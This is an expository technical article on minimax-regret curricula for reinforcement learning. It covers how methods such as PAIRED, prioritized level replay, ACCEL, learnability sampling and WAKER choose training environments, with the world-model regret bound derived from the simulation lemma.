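# Minimax-regret curricula for training world models that are robust across environments

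## World models, families of environments and minimax regret

A world model is a neural network that learns from experience to simulate an environment. It takes in what an agent has seen and done so far and predicts what will follow from the agent's next action. If the predictions are good enough, the agent can practise inside the model instead of in the real environment, where practice is slow and a fall can break a robot. But the predictions have to be good wherever the agent may later go. A model that is accurate on flat ground and wrong on steep ground will produce agents that fall over on hills, and their trainers may not find out until the robot is on a hill.

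Minimax-regret curricula aim to prevent this. In machine learning, a curriculum is a rule for deciding which environments a learner trains on and when. These curricula direct data collection to the environments where the world model's estimated error is highest, before anyone has specified the agent's task. They draw on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, and on regret, a measure from decision theory of how far a choice falls short of the best one available. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) combined the two in an algorithm named WAKER.

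### How a world model works

An agent rarely sees the full state of its surroundings. A single camera image of a walking robot shows where the legs are but not how fast they are moving. The first part of a world model, the encoder, therefore takes in the whole history of observations and actions, usually through a recurrent network (one that carries a memory forward from step to step), and compresses it into a short list of numbers, the latent state *z*. Ideally *z* holds everything in the past that bears on the future, so that one can throw the history away and predict just as well from *z* alone. The second part, the latent dynamics, takes the current latent state and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next latent state. In symbols, with observations *o*, actions *a*, encoder *q* and learned dynamics T̂:

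$$z_t = q(o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad z_{t+1} \sim \hat{T}(\cdot \mid z_t, a_t)$$

In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an influential early system that compressed each 64-by-64-pixel frame into 32 numbers. They add that a world model need not reproduce its surroundings in full detail, so long as it keeps what matters for prediction and control. Many systems also have a reward predictor, which estimates the reward for a latent state, and some have a decoder that turns latent states back into images that people can view.

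A policy is a rule for choosing actions. To train one inside a world model, the system encodes a moment from stored real experience. The policy chooses an action, the latent dynamics produce the next state, and the reward predictor predicts the reward. Repeating this cycle for a fixed number of steps (15 in the experiments of Rigter and colleagues) produces an imagined rollout, which uses no steps in the real environment. The system then adjusts the policy to raise the total predicted reward and starts again from another stored moment.

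The procedure has a characteristic weakness that Zidan and colleagues call model bias. Each prediction builds on the one before, so small errors grow along a rollout. Worse, training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well in the model, even when it scores well only because the model is wrong. For example, if the model predicts that a foot will grip a slope where it would actually slip, stepping there will seem to be a good way to move fast, and the policy will learn to rely on it.

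### Exploring first, learning the task later

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function. Reward-free learning has two phases, and the reward arrives only in the second.

In the first phase, the agent collects observations and actions under an exploration policy, for instance one that seeks out situations where the world model predicts badly, and the world model trains on this data. In the second phase, someone supplies a reward function, such as one that rewards forward speed. Rigter and colleagues then label each stored step with the reward it would have earned, fit a reward predictor to the labels and train a policy entirely in imagination, without collecting further data. In their experiments with a simulated two-legged robot, they used one world model to train policies for five tasks: walking, running, standing, flipping and walking backward.

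One round of data collection can serve many tasks, but nobody knows during collection which of the model's errors will matter. A trainer who knew that the task was to walk forward could accept a model that predicted somersaults badly. When the task is unknown, the model has to be accurate wherever a future task might lead. There are also no task scores to show which environments the agent needs to practice in more. According to Rigter and colleagues, every earlier method for automatically choosing training environments relied on some kind of task-specific reward.

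### One robot, many terrains

The same robot's environments differ in their terrain, which Rigter and colleagues generate with Perlin noise, a standard technique for producing random landscapes. The amplitude, between 0 and 1, sets the height of the bumps, and the length scale, between 0.2 and 2, sets the distance between them. Low amplitude with a long length scale gives gentle, nearly flat ground, while high amplitude with a short length scale gives steep ridges close together. Each pair of values is an environment's parameter setting, θ, also called a level, and Θ is the set of all permitted pairs.

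Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave such a family its formal definition, the underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state, an observation function that determines what the agent sees, and a reward function with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The underspecified version adds the free parameters Θ and lets the transition function depend on them:

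$$T_\Theta : S \times A \times \Theta \to \Delta(S)$$

Δ(*S*) is the set of probability distributions over states. Fixing θ reduces the family to one ordinary environment. Dennis and colleagues let θ change at every time step, which covers cases such as a changing external force on a robot. Rigter and colleagues hold θ constant for an episode and leave out the reward function because they have no task yet.

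They also train a single world model for the whole family instead of one per terrain. The robot does not receive θ as an input, so the recurrent encoder has to infer the terrain from the images so far. Sharing one model lets data from one slope improve predictions on similar slopes. However, the terrains also compete for influence on the fit, and the one that makes up most of the data has most of that influence.

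The simplest way to collect the data is domain randomization, which draws θ at random from a fixed distribution, usually a uniform one. Uniform sampling allocates training data poorly. The steepest corner of the range, with amplitude above 0.8 and length scale below 0.4, covers a fifth of the amplitudes and a ninth of the length scales, so about 2% of uniform draws land there. In a full training run for the walking robot, that corner would get about 160,000 of the 7.4 million steps. Gentle ground keeps receiving its full share long after the model has learned to predict it, because the sampling distribution doesn't change as the model learns.

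The benefit of extra data depends on why the model is wrong. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. For example, the model may be uncertain about how a foot lands on a kind of slope that the robot has met only twice, and further visits to such slopes reduce this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment itself, such as an unpredictable gust of wind, and more data cannot remove it.

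An average over all terrains can hide poor performance on a few of them, so Rigter and colleagues measure robustness by CVaR 0.1 (conditional value at risk at the 10% level), the average performance over the worst 10% of runs. They test each policy on 100 uniformly drawn terrains and average the ten lowest scores.

With data from uniform sampling, the walking policy scored about 900 on average and 749 on the worst tenth. For running, the scores were 398 and 280. These gaps do not prove that the model was at fault, since steep ground may slow any robot, however well trained. Better evidence comes from the same experiments, in which the researchers used their knowledge of the domain to direct 80% of the sampling to the steep corner. The worst-tenth score then rose to 792 for walking and 306 for running, but fell from 730 to 712 for backward walking. Average walking performance also fell, to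 874. Because the walking scores varied by 30 to 40 points between training runs, these results only suggest that uniform sampling collects too little data on steep terrain.

### Regret

A raw score runs together two things, how hard the terrain is and how well the policy copes with it. Regret separates them by comparing the policy with the best that anyone could do in the same place. Write *V*(π, θ) for the return of policy π on level θ, meaning the total discounted reward that it earns on average, and π*<sub>θ</sub> for the best policy on that level. Then

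$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = V(\pi^*_\theta, \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

The best policy may be a different one for each θ, and often no single policy matches all of them. The minimax-regret criterion asks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\pi_{\text{regret}} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \text{Regret}(\pi, \theta)$$

Rigter and colleagues credit the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage and his *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951).

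To see how minimax regret differs from the obvious alternatives, suppose there are three candidate policies and two terrains, an easy one where the best possible return is 10 and a hard one where it is 3.

| | Easy terrain | Hard terrain | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10 | 3 | | | |
| Policy X | 8.5 | 1.2 | 4.85 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Policy Y | 4 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 6 |
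| Policy Z | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Choosing by average return selects Z, which is perfect on easy terrain and useless on hard terrain. Choosing by worst return selects Y. Choosing by minimax regret selects X, which falls short of the best return by 1.5 on easy terrain and 1.8 on hard terrain. Its largest regret is therefore 1.8, compared with 6 for Y and 3 for Z.

All three rules have long been studied in the theory of decisions under ignorance, where the chooser knows which situations are possible but not how probable they are. Dennis and colleagues match each rule to a training method. Domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. Training against an adversary that minimizes the agent's return corresponds to Wald's maximin principle, which judges a choice by its worst outcome. The third rule is Savage's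 minimax regret.

The argument for Savage's rule over Wald's rests on environments where no policy can do well. In the table, choosing Y over X gives up 4.5 points on the easy terrain to gain 1.3 on the hard one. Every policy has low returns on the hard terrain, so that terrain alone determines the worst case, however much the policies differ elsewhere. If we added a third terrain, a vertical wall on which the best possible return is 0, all three policies would score 0 there. Each policy's worst return would then be 0, and Wald's rule would rank them equally. Their regret on the wall would also be 0, because no policy could do better, so the maximum regrets in the last column of the table would not change.

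The difference matters even more when the criterion determines which environments the agent trains in. An adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's return has an incentive to produce the wall. In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, such an adversary tends to put the goal where the agent cannot reach it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) draws the same contrast, noting that a search for high regret skips both impossible levels and levels the agent has already mastered, leaving those where some policy does much better than the current one.

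Dennis and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem. Suppose that every outcome is either a success or a failure, that returns within each class vary by less than the gap between the two classes, and that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then every minimax-regret policy also succeeds on all of those levels. The policy assumed to exist has a regret smaller than the gap on every level, so its maximum regret is also smaller than the gap. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap there, so it cannot minimize maximum regret.

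Neither of the other rules has this property. Suppose one policy earns 0 in both of two environments, and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximin prefers the first policy because its worst result is 0 rather than −1. Averaging fails in a different example with five environments, where one policy earns 75 and succeeds in all of them, while each of five other policies averages 80 but is not guaranteed to succeed. Averaging ranks all five of those policies above the one that always succeeds.

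The theorem depends heavily on its last assumption, that an all-round policy exists. Beukman and colleagues describe a case where no such policy exists. Two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finding the goal and −1 for missing it. It can only guess, so its largest regret cannot fall below 1. If the family also contains ordinary mazes, where regret never exceeds 0.9, then a policy that guesses evenly in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze still satisfies the minimax-regret criterion, because the criterion limits only the largest regret.

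A more practical obstacle is that calculating regret requires the return of the best policy on each level, which is unknown for most environments. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, calls exact computation generally intractable. This is also why Rigter and colleagues report CVaR in their tests although their stated aim is minimax regret. Methods that use regret to choose training environments therefore need a measurable proxy. Two established methods, PAIRED and prioritized level replay, compute theirs from the rewards that agents earn during training. The reward-free setting lacks these rewards too, so WAKER uses an estimate of the world model's error instead.

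## How regret-based curricula choose environments when the reward is known

When the trainer knows the task, it can easily measure the agent's return on each level. Calculating regret also requires the best policy's return, which is unknown. PAIRED estimates that return with a second agent. Prioritized level replay and its successors instead use quantities that the learner already computes.

### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

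PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains three neural networks together. A generator builds levels. The protagonist is the agent that the trainer wants to end up with, and the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same levels. In the maze experiments, the generator places the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time. Both agents play the finished maze several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

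$$\text{Regret}(\theta) \approx \max_{\tau^A} U^\theta(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\left[U^\theta(\tau^P)\right]$$

Here τ<sup>A</sup> and τ<sup>P</sup> are single runs by the antagonist and the protagonist, and *U* is the discounted return of a run. The generator and the antagonist learn to raise the estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

The generator gets no reward for a maze with a walled-off goal, because both agents score zero there. If the reward function gives more for reaching the goal quickly, the generator does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, since the antagonist finishes easy mazes sooner. Once the protagonist can solve such mazes, the generator has to build harder ones, so difficulty rises without anyone having to define it.

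At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's protagonist has a minimax-regret policy at such an equilibrium, provided that the antagonist and the generator are also jointly a best response to the protagonist. The proof treats the antagonist and generator as a single player who picks a level and a policy for it. This player gains whatever the protagonist loses, so the game is zero-sum and the minimax theorem applies. Because the combined player could pick the best policy for any level, the protagonist minimizes its true maximum regret.

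Without the joint condition, the three players can be in equilibrium when neither agent can open doors and the generator builds none. The generator gains nothing by adding a door, because the antagonist would fail too, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to open doors it never meets. Yet the protagonist's regret on levels with doors could be large. From equilibrium alone, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. They also note that training several agents against each other may never reach an equilibrium.

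PAIRED did well in the maze experiments. On two hard, human-designed layouts, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained with domain randomization never reached it in the first layout, and those trained against a return-minimizing adversary reached it in 10% and 0% of trials. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), PAIRED did worse in a car-racing simulator. The generator settled on tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, the tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on simple ones.

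### Prioritized level replay

A generator is hard to train because it makes a long series of placements and receives only one score at the end. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) introduced a method, PLR, that doesn't train a generator. PLR samples levels at random, records them in a level buffer, and replays those where the agent seems to have the most left to learn. It needs only an identifier that can reload each level, such as a random seed, and no control over how levels are generated.

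The score depends on the agent's value function *V*, a network that predicts the return the agent will collect from a given state onward. The temporal-difference error, or TD-error, compares the prediction before a step with the reward for that step plus the prediction after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Adding up the later errors with shrinking weights gives the generalized advantage estimate, which measures how much better or worse the rest of the episode went than *V* predicted at time *t*. In symbols,

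$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\,\delta_T$$

A level's score is the average size of that estimate over an episode of *T* steps, ignoring its sign:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}|A_t|$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights on later errors shrink. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel expected high scores on levels at the edge of the agent's ability. On a level that the agent always fails, the value function learns to predict failure correctly. On a level where the agent has begun to succeed occasionally, its returns keep changing, so the predictions are often wrong.

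PLR turns the scores into sampling probabilities by rank. The highest-scoring level gets weight 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3, and a temperature β sharpens or flattens the differences. Proportional weights, and always choosing the top level, both tended to work worse. Because a score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level, PLR mixes in a second distribution that favors levels it has not played for a long time. With *c* for the current episode count and *C<sub>i</sub>* for the count when level *i* last came up,

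$$P_S(i) = \frac{(1/\text{rank}(S_i))^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}(S_j))^{1/\beta}}, \qquad P_C(i) = \frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

$$P_{\text{replay}}(i) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(i) + \rho\,P_C(i)$$

For example, an agent might have last played three levels, in descending order of score, 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago. With β = 1, the score distribution gives them 55%, 27% and 18%, and the staleness distribution gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. If ρ is 0.1, the replay probabilities are about 50%, 28% and 22%. At the start of each episode, PLR randomly either replays a level drawn from this distribution or tries a new one.

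On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 procedurally generated games, PLR improved performance on unseen levels in 10 games compared with uniform sampling.

### Robust PLR and the usual regret proxies

The original PLR had no robustness guarantee. Jiang and colleagues gave one for a modified version, usually called robust PLR, which uses a different score and trains on different data.

The average absolute error is a poor stand-in for regret, and favoring levels with large errors can push the agent toward policies whose results vary widely. Two other scores have become standard. Positive value loss keeps only the cases where the episode went better than predicted:

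$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(A_t,\, 0)$$

Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, replaces the unknown best return with the highest return that the agent has so far achieved on the level:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right)$$

The change to the training data is less intuitive. The original PLR updates the agent on new random levels as well as replayed ones. Robust PLR still plays the random levels, but only to score them, and the agent learns from replayed levels alone. To justify this, Jiang and colleagues model training as a game with two teachers. One picks levels of maximum regret and supplies a fraction *p* of the training, while the other picks levels at random and supplies the rest. If returns lie between *B*<sup>−</sup> and *B*<sup>+</sup>, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within

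$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)(1 - p)$$

of the smallest achievable value. With returns between 0 and 1 and half the training on random levels, this allowance equals 1, as large as regret can be, so the bound guarantees nothing. The problem is not just a loose proof, since Jiang and colleagues show that for every *p* there are environments that come within a constant factor of the bound. The random teacher rewards policies that do well on typical levels at the expense of rare hard ones. When all the training comes from replay, *p* is 1 and the allowance disappears.

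In the car-racing experiments, robust PLR trained agents on half as much data as PLR, with half as many updates, yet its agents drove significantly better on 20 replicas of Formula One tracks. The guarantee holds only at equilibrium, which training may not reach, and it assumes a teacher that maximizes regret, whereas the algorithm can only maximize a proxy for regret.

### ACCEL: editing levels that scored well

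Random search also becomes inefficient as the space of levels grows, because few random levels fall at the edge of a skilled agent's ability. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed making small changes to levels that had already scored highly. Its algorithm, ACCEL, trains the agent on a replayed level, edits that level (for example, by adding or removing a few walls), and runs the agent on the edited version without training on it. If the estimated regret is high, ACCEL adds the edited level to the buffer. The method assumes that regret varies smoothly with θ, so that the neighbors of a high-regret level tend to have high regret too.

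In the maze experiments, ACCEL starts with empty rooms, which become more complex through successive edits. Its agents solved 53% of mazes measuring 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than any in training, compared with 25% for robust PLR. For a simulated two-legged walker on rough ground, ACCEL reached close to 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times as much as the next-best method.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tried to separate the effects of editing levels and starting with simple ones. Editing improved performance, but the simple start mattered more for the walker than for the mazes. It is therefore unclear how much of ACCEL's advantage would remain over a plain method that also began with easy levels.

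### What the proxies measure

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the proxies pick out the right levels, using a simulator where a wheeled robot has to reach a goal using laser distance readings. They took their best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. They then compared each level's proxy scores with the agent's success rate.

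MaxMC did not correlate with how much the agent had left to learn on a level, and it correlated slightly with success. That is the wrong direction for a regret estimate, because regret is roughly the failure rate on a solvable level where the agent either succeeds or fails. Positive value loss correlated weakly with how much was left to learn, but its values were so scattered that it ranked many levels the agent had already mastered alongside useful ones.

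Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings cannot tell how hard a level will be. Suppose, for example, that success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, with no discounting, and that the scores are computed only at the start of an episode, on a level the agent solves with probability *p*. If the value function correctly predicted *p*, positive value loss would average *p*(1 − *p*), and MaxMC would equal the true regret, 1 − *p*, on any level the agent had solved at least once. If the value function instead predicts the same average *v* on every level because they all look alike at the start, neither score tracks regret. Positive value loss becomes *p*(1 − *v*), which rises with *p* even though regret falls, and MaxMC becomes 1 − *v* on every level the agent has ever solved, however often it solves it.

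Rutherford and colleagues propose learnability as a replacement, defined as *p*(1 − *p*), a formula from earlier work on curricula. Here *p* is the agent's success rate on a level, which is its chance of experiencing a success it can learn from, and 1 − *p* is its room for improvement. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the agent solves a level half the time, drops to 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, and is zero for levels that are impossible or fully mastered. Their algorithm, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures success rates by running the agent on, typically, 5,000 random levels. It then trains the agent on a mixture of the 1,000 most learnable levels and new random ones before repeating the measurement.

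The measure of robustness was each agent's average success rate on its own worst levels out of 10,000 solvable ones. Each agent was rerun on those levels so that bad luck in the first measurement did not distort the result. SFL beat the established methods on this measure in the robot simulator, in mazes and in another family of grid-world tasks. But in the single-robot version of the simulator, all methods had similar average success over the full set of levels.

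The same experiments also scored levels by failure rate, using only levels already known to be solvable, which no ordinary curriculum could do. This score matched SFL, which is good evidence that regret is a sound target and that the problem lies in the approximations. The score did poorly once the pool included unsolvable levels, because it ranked those highest.

Estimating learnability takes extra runs, which are practical only with a fast simulator. The definition also assumes that levels are deterministic and that every attempt either succeeds or fails. If success depends on luck, as in T-mazes where the agent can only guess, learnability would stay at its maximum however long the agent trained.

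### New scores in 2026

Rutherford and colleagues gave up on approximating regret, but Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tried to approximate it better. They object that positive value loss is high when an agent does better than expected, while on hard levels the agent does worse than expected. MaxMC needs at least one good run, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

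Their score, maximized negative advantage (MNA), looks for the most promising point that the agent reached during a run. In a deterministic environment with an accurate value function, the best policy must earn at least as much as the agent would by repeating its actions up to any point in the run and then following its current policy. This gives a lower bound on regret:

$$\text{Regret} \;\ge\; \max_{0 \le n \le T}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^n V(s_n)\right) - V(s_0)$$

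Suppose an agent in a maze with a locked door starts with a predicted return of 0.3. In one run it finds the key, which raises the prediction to 0.8, then gets lost and earns nothing. Without discounting, the bound is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, because a policy that always fetched the key and then acted as the agent does now would average 0.8. With λ = 1, positive value loss for the same run is zero, because the final return was below the prediction at every step.

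Learned value functions are inaccurate, so the working version of MNA uses shorter stretches of the run and averages over their lengths and starting points. An overestimate can still give an impossible level a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. That rule also excludes solvable levels that the agent cannot solve yet, which may have the highest regret.

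The MNA score is paired with a generator that builds each part of a level only when the agent is about to see it, so that the generator gets feedback throughout the episode. In experiments, MNA outperformed the existing approximations, and MNA and the generator together did better than earlier methods, especially in large environments.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much the policy changes when the agent trains on it. PACE makes a provisional update after one run on the level and measures the distance between the old and new network parameters, written φ here, before discarding the update. If the update follows the gradient of the expected return *J* with step size α, the change in parameters is α∇*J*. A first-order approximation of the improvement in return is then

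$$\Delta J \approx \nabla J^\top(\phi_{\text{new}} - \phi_{\text{old}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\lVert \phi_{\text{new}} - \phi_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

The method needs no success rates and no estimate of the best return. Yuan and colleagues describe the derivation as motivation rather than an exact account of training, because it assumes a single step directly along the gradient. A gradient estimated from one run is also noisy, so a level with erratic returns might produce a large update even if the agent learns little from it. The approximation also covers only improvement on the level itself, not on levels the agent has not yet encountered.

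On 12 human-designed mazes, PACE's interquartile mean solve rate (the average of the middle half of the results) was 96%, compared with 81% for PLR, the next-best method. In Craftax, a survival game with much longer tasks, PACE's interquartile mean was 0.69 and robust PLR's was 0.62, but their confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The comparison included domain randomization, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL, but not SFL, the strongest published challenge to those baselines.

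### Domain randomization as a rival

Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) found in *JaxUED* that these methods had little or no advantage in mazes over domain randomization, which they ought to beat because it makes no estimates. They rewrote the main algorithms in a fast common library and trained each one ten times. Domain randomization solved 69% of the test mazes, compared with 72% for PLR and ACCEL, 66% for robust PLR and 61% for PAIRED. The spread between training runs was 5 to 16 percentage points, larger than most of these differences.

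In an earlier codebase, domain randomization scored 62% and robust PLR 71%. One possible reason for the change is that the older code ran domain randomization inside PLR's training loop, which switches to new levels after a fixed number of steps and loses the data from unfinished episodes. Coward and colleagues ran domain randomization in a separate loop.

A curriculum that selects from random levels depends on the levels its generator produces, and this pool had a larger effect than the choice among most of the methods. Cutting the maximum number of walls from 60 to 25 reduced domain randomization's solve rate from 69% to 54%, PLR's to 47%, and robust PLR's to 46%.

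*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, October 2026) is the largest comparison outside mazes. It tested 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, with eight terrain parameters controlling slopes, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks. During training, the value function received a scan of the ground so that value-based scores could distinguish between terrains.

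Their comparison includes a control that earlier studies lacked, domain randomization that draws only easy levels, at a tenth of full difficulty. They also test a standard curriculum from legged robotics, which moves a robot to harder terrain when it succeeds and to easier terrain when it falls well short of the commanded distance. The results below are success rates, in percent, for three of the robots. "Random" means random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and "new" means types of structured terrain that no method trained on.

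| Method | Go1, random | Go1, new | Barkour, random | Barkour, new | Spot, random | Spot, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 14.9 | 9.9 |
| Domain randomization, easy levels | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 8.0 |
| Robotics terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 | 14.3 | 10.2 |
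| Learnability score | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 | 17.4 | 17.1 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 | 17.6 | 14.9 |

On random terrain, most of the differences come from starting on easy levels. For the Go1 robot, restricting domain randomization to easy levels raised success by 27 points, and ACCEL, which also starts from easy levels, did 8 points worse than that control. The test somewhat favors easy training, because terrain at a quarter of full difficulty resembles the levels those robots trained on.

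Selecting environments by score has a clearer benefit on new terrain. ACCEL beat easy-level domain randomization there by 6 to 10 points on all three robots in the table. Robust PLR, which draws from the same full range as ordinary domain randomization, beat it there by 8 points on Go1 and 15 on Barkour, but by almost nothing on Spot.

No method was among the best in all 20 combinations of robot and level set. The robotics curriculum was among the best in 13, ACCEL in 11, and full-range domain randomization in none. Gilewicz and colleagues count a method as among the best if it was the best or not significantly worse than the best. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the counts are approximate. Their learnability method scores levels inside robust PLR's buffer instead of periodically rebuilding the buffer as SFL does.

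Domain randomization's strong results in the JaxUED mazes therefore do not carry over to these robots when it samples the full range of terrain. Most full-difficulty levels are too hard for the robots. Even the best method solved fewer than 20% of these levels on four of the five robots, so uniform sampling uses much of the training on terrain where the robot mostly falls. A fair test of any scoring method needs a domain-randomization baseline with the same starting levels.

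### Where the reward enters

Every one of these methods needs a task before it can choose a level, although the reward enters at different points.

| Method | Basis for choosing levels | Where it needs the task |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Antagonist's return minus protagonist's | Both returns are sums of rewards |
| PLR, and positive value loss in robust PLR and ACCEL | TD-errors | Each error includes *r<sub>t</sub>*, and *V* predicts future reward |
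| MaxMC | Highest past return minus *V* | Both terms |
| SFL | Success rate | A definition of success |
| MNA | Best predicted return along a run | The rewards, *V*, and a record of solved levels |
| PACE | Size of the policy update | The update follows the gradient of the return |
| Robotics terrain curriculum | Success and distance traveled | A command to walk and a definition of success |

Setting all rewards to zero would not solve this problem. The value function would learn to predict zero everywhere, so every TD-error would go to zero and all levels would get the same score. PAIRED's two agents would have equal returns on every level, and PACE would have no gradient.

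The rest of the method does not depend on rewards. A program can generate random levels, store them in a buffer, rank them, revisit old ones and edit them without knowing the task, as long as it has another score to rank them by. A world model's prediction error is a candidate, because the program can compute it by comparing the model's prediction with the agent's next observation, whatever the task. But ranking levels by prediction error helps minimize worst-case regret only if a small error in the model also keeps regret small for the policies trained inside it.

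## Why a small worst-case model error implies a small worst-case regret

Rigter and colleagues prove that if a world model predicts an environment accurately enough, the best policy in the model performs nearly as well in the real environment as the best policy there, so its regret is small. This holds for any reward function. The proof takes only a few lines given one standard result. The guarantee is limited by the accuracy it requires. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model's average error must be a fraction of one percent.

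### Minimax regret without a reward function

The ordinary minimax-regret criterion picks a policy for a known task. During reward-free exploration there is no task yet, so the trainer has to pick a world model and derive the policy later. Let R be a reward function, and let π̂*<sub>θ,R</sub> be the policy that earns the highest return inside the model for environment θ and reward R. The reward-free minimax regret problem of Rigter and colleagues is to find the world model

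$$W^* = \arg\min_{W} \; \max_{\theta \in \Theta,\, R} \; \text{Regret}(\hat{\pi}^*_{\theta,R},\, \theta,\, R)$$

The maximum is over all reward functions and all environments. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so returns and regrets are at most 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

The analysis requires two assumptions. The first is that, for any reward function and any θ, the trainer can find the optimal policy in the model. Rigter and colleagues consider this reasonable because the policy can train in the model without limit, though they acknowledge that actual training will only approximate the optimal policy.

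The second assumption is that the encoder, which compresses the agent's history into a latent state, keeps enough information for some exact latent dynamics *T* to exist. Under *T*, every policy earns the same return in the latent space as in the real environment, for every reward function and every θ. If the encoder discarded a leg's speed, for instance, no rule for predicting the next latent state could make up for the loss. Given this assumption, the only source of error is the difference between the learned dynamics T̂ and *T*.

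### The proof

The proof measures that difference by total variation distance. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over next states, this is

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z}|P(z) - Q(z)|$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If a foot grips a slope 60% of the time and slips otherwise, and the model gives gripping a 90% probability, the distance is 0.3. A model that gives each side of a fair coin a 50% probability has no error by this measure, even though the result of each toss is unpredictable.

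The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how far a policy's return in a simulator can differ from its return in reality. Fix θ and R, and write *V*(π) for the real return of a policy and V̂(π) for its return inside the model. Now run the policy inside the model. At each step, compare the next state that the model predicts with the next state that the true dynamics would produce, valuing both by the return the policy would go on to earn in reality. The discounted sum of these differences is exactly the gap between the two returns:

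$$\hat{V}(\pi) - V(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim d(\pi)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \hat{T}}\,V^{\pi}(z') - \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim T}\,V^{\pi}(z')\Big]$$

Here *V*<sup>π</sup>(*z*′) is the real return from state *z*′ onward, and *d*(π) is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. Step *t* has weight (1−γ)γ<sup>t</sup> in this distribution, so early steps count more and the weights add up to 1.

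No value of *V*<sup>π</sup> exceeds 1/(1−γ), so Rigter and colleagues limit the size of the bracket to 2/(1−γ) times the total variation distance. This gives their version of the lemma:

$$|\hat{V}(\pi) - V(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim d(\pi)}\Big[\text{TV}\big(\hat{T}(\cdot|z,a),\, T(\cdot|z,a)\big)\Big]$$

One factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because the model can be wrong at every step, and the other because a single wrong step can affect all later rewards.

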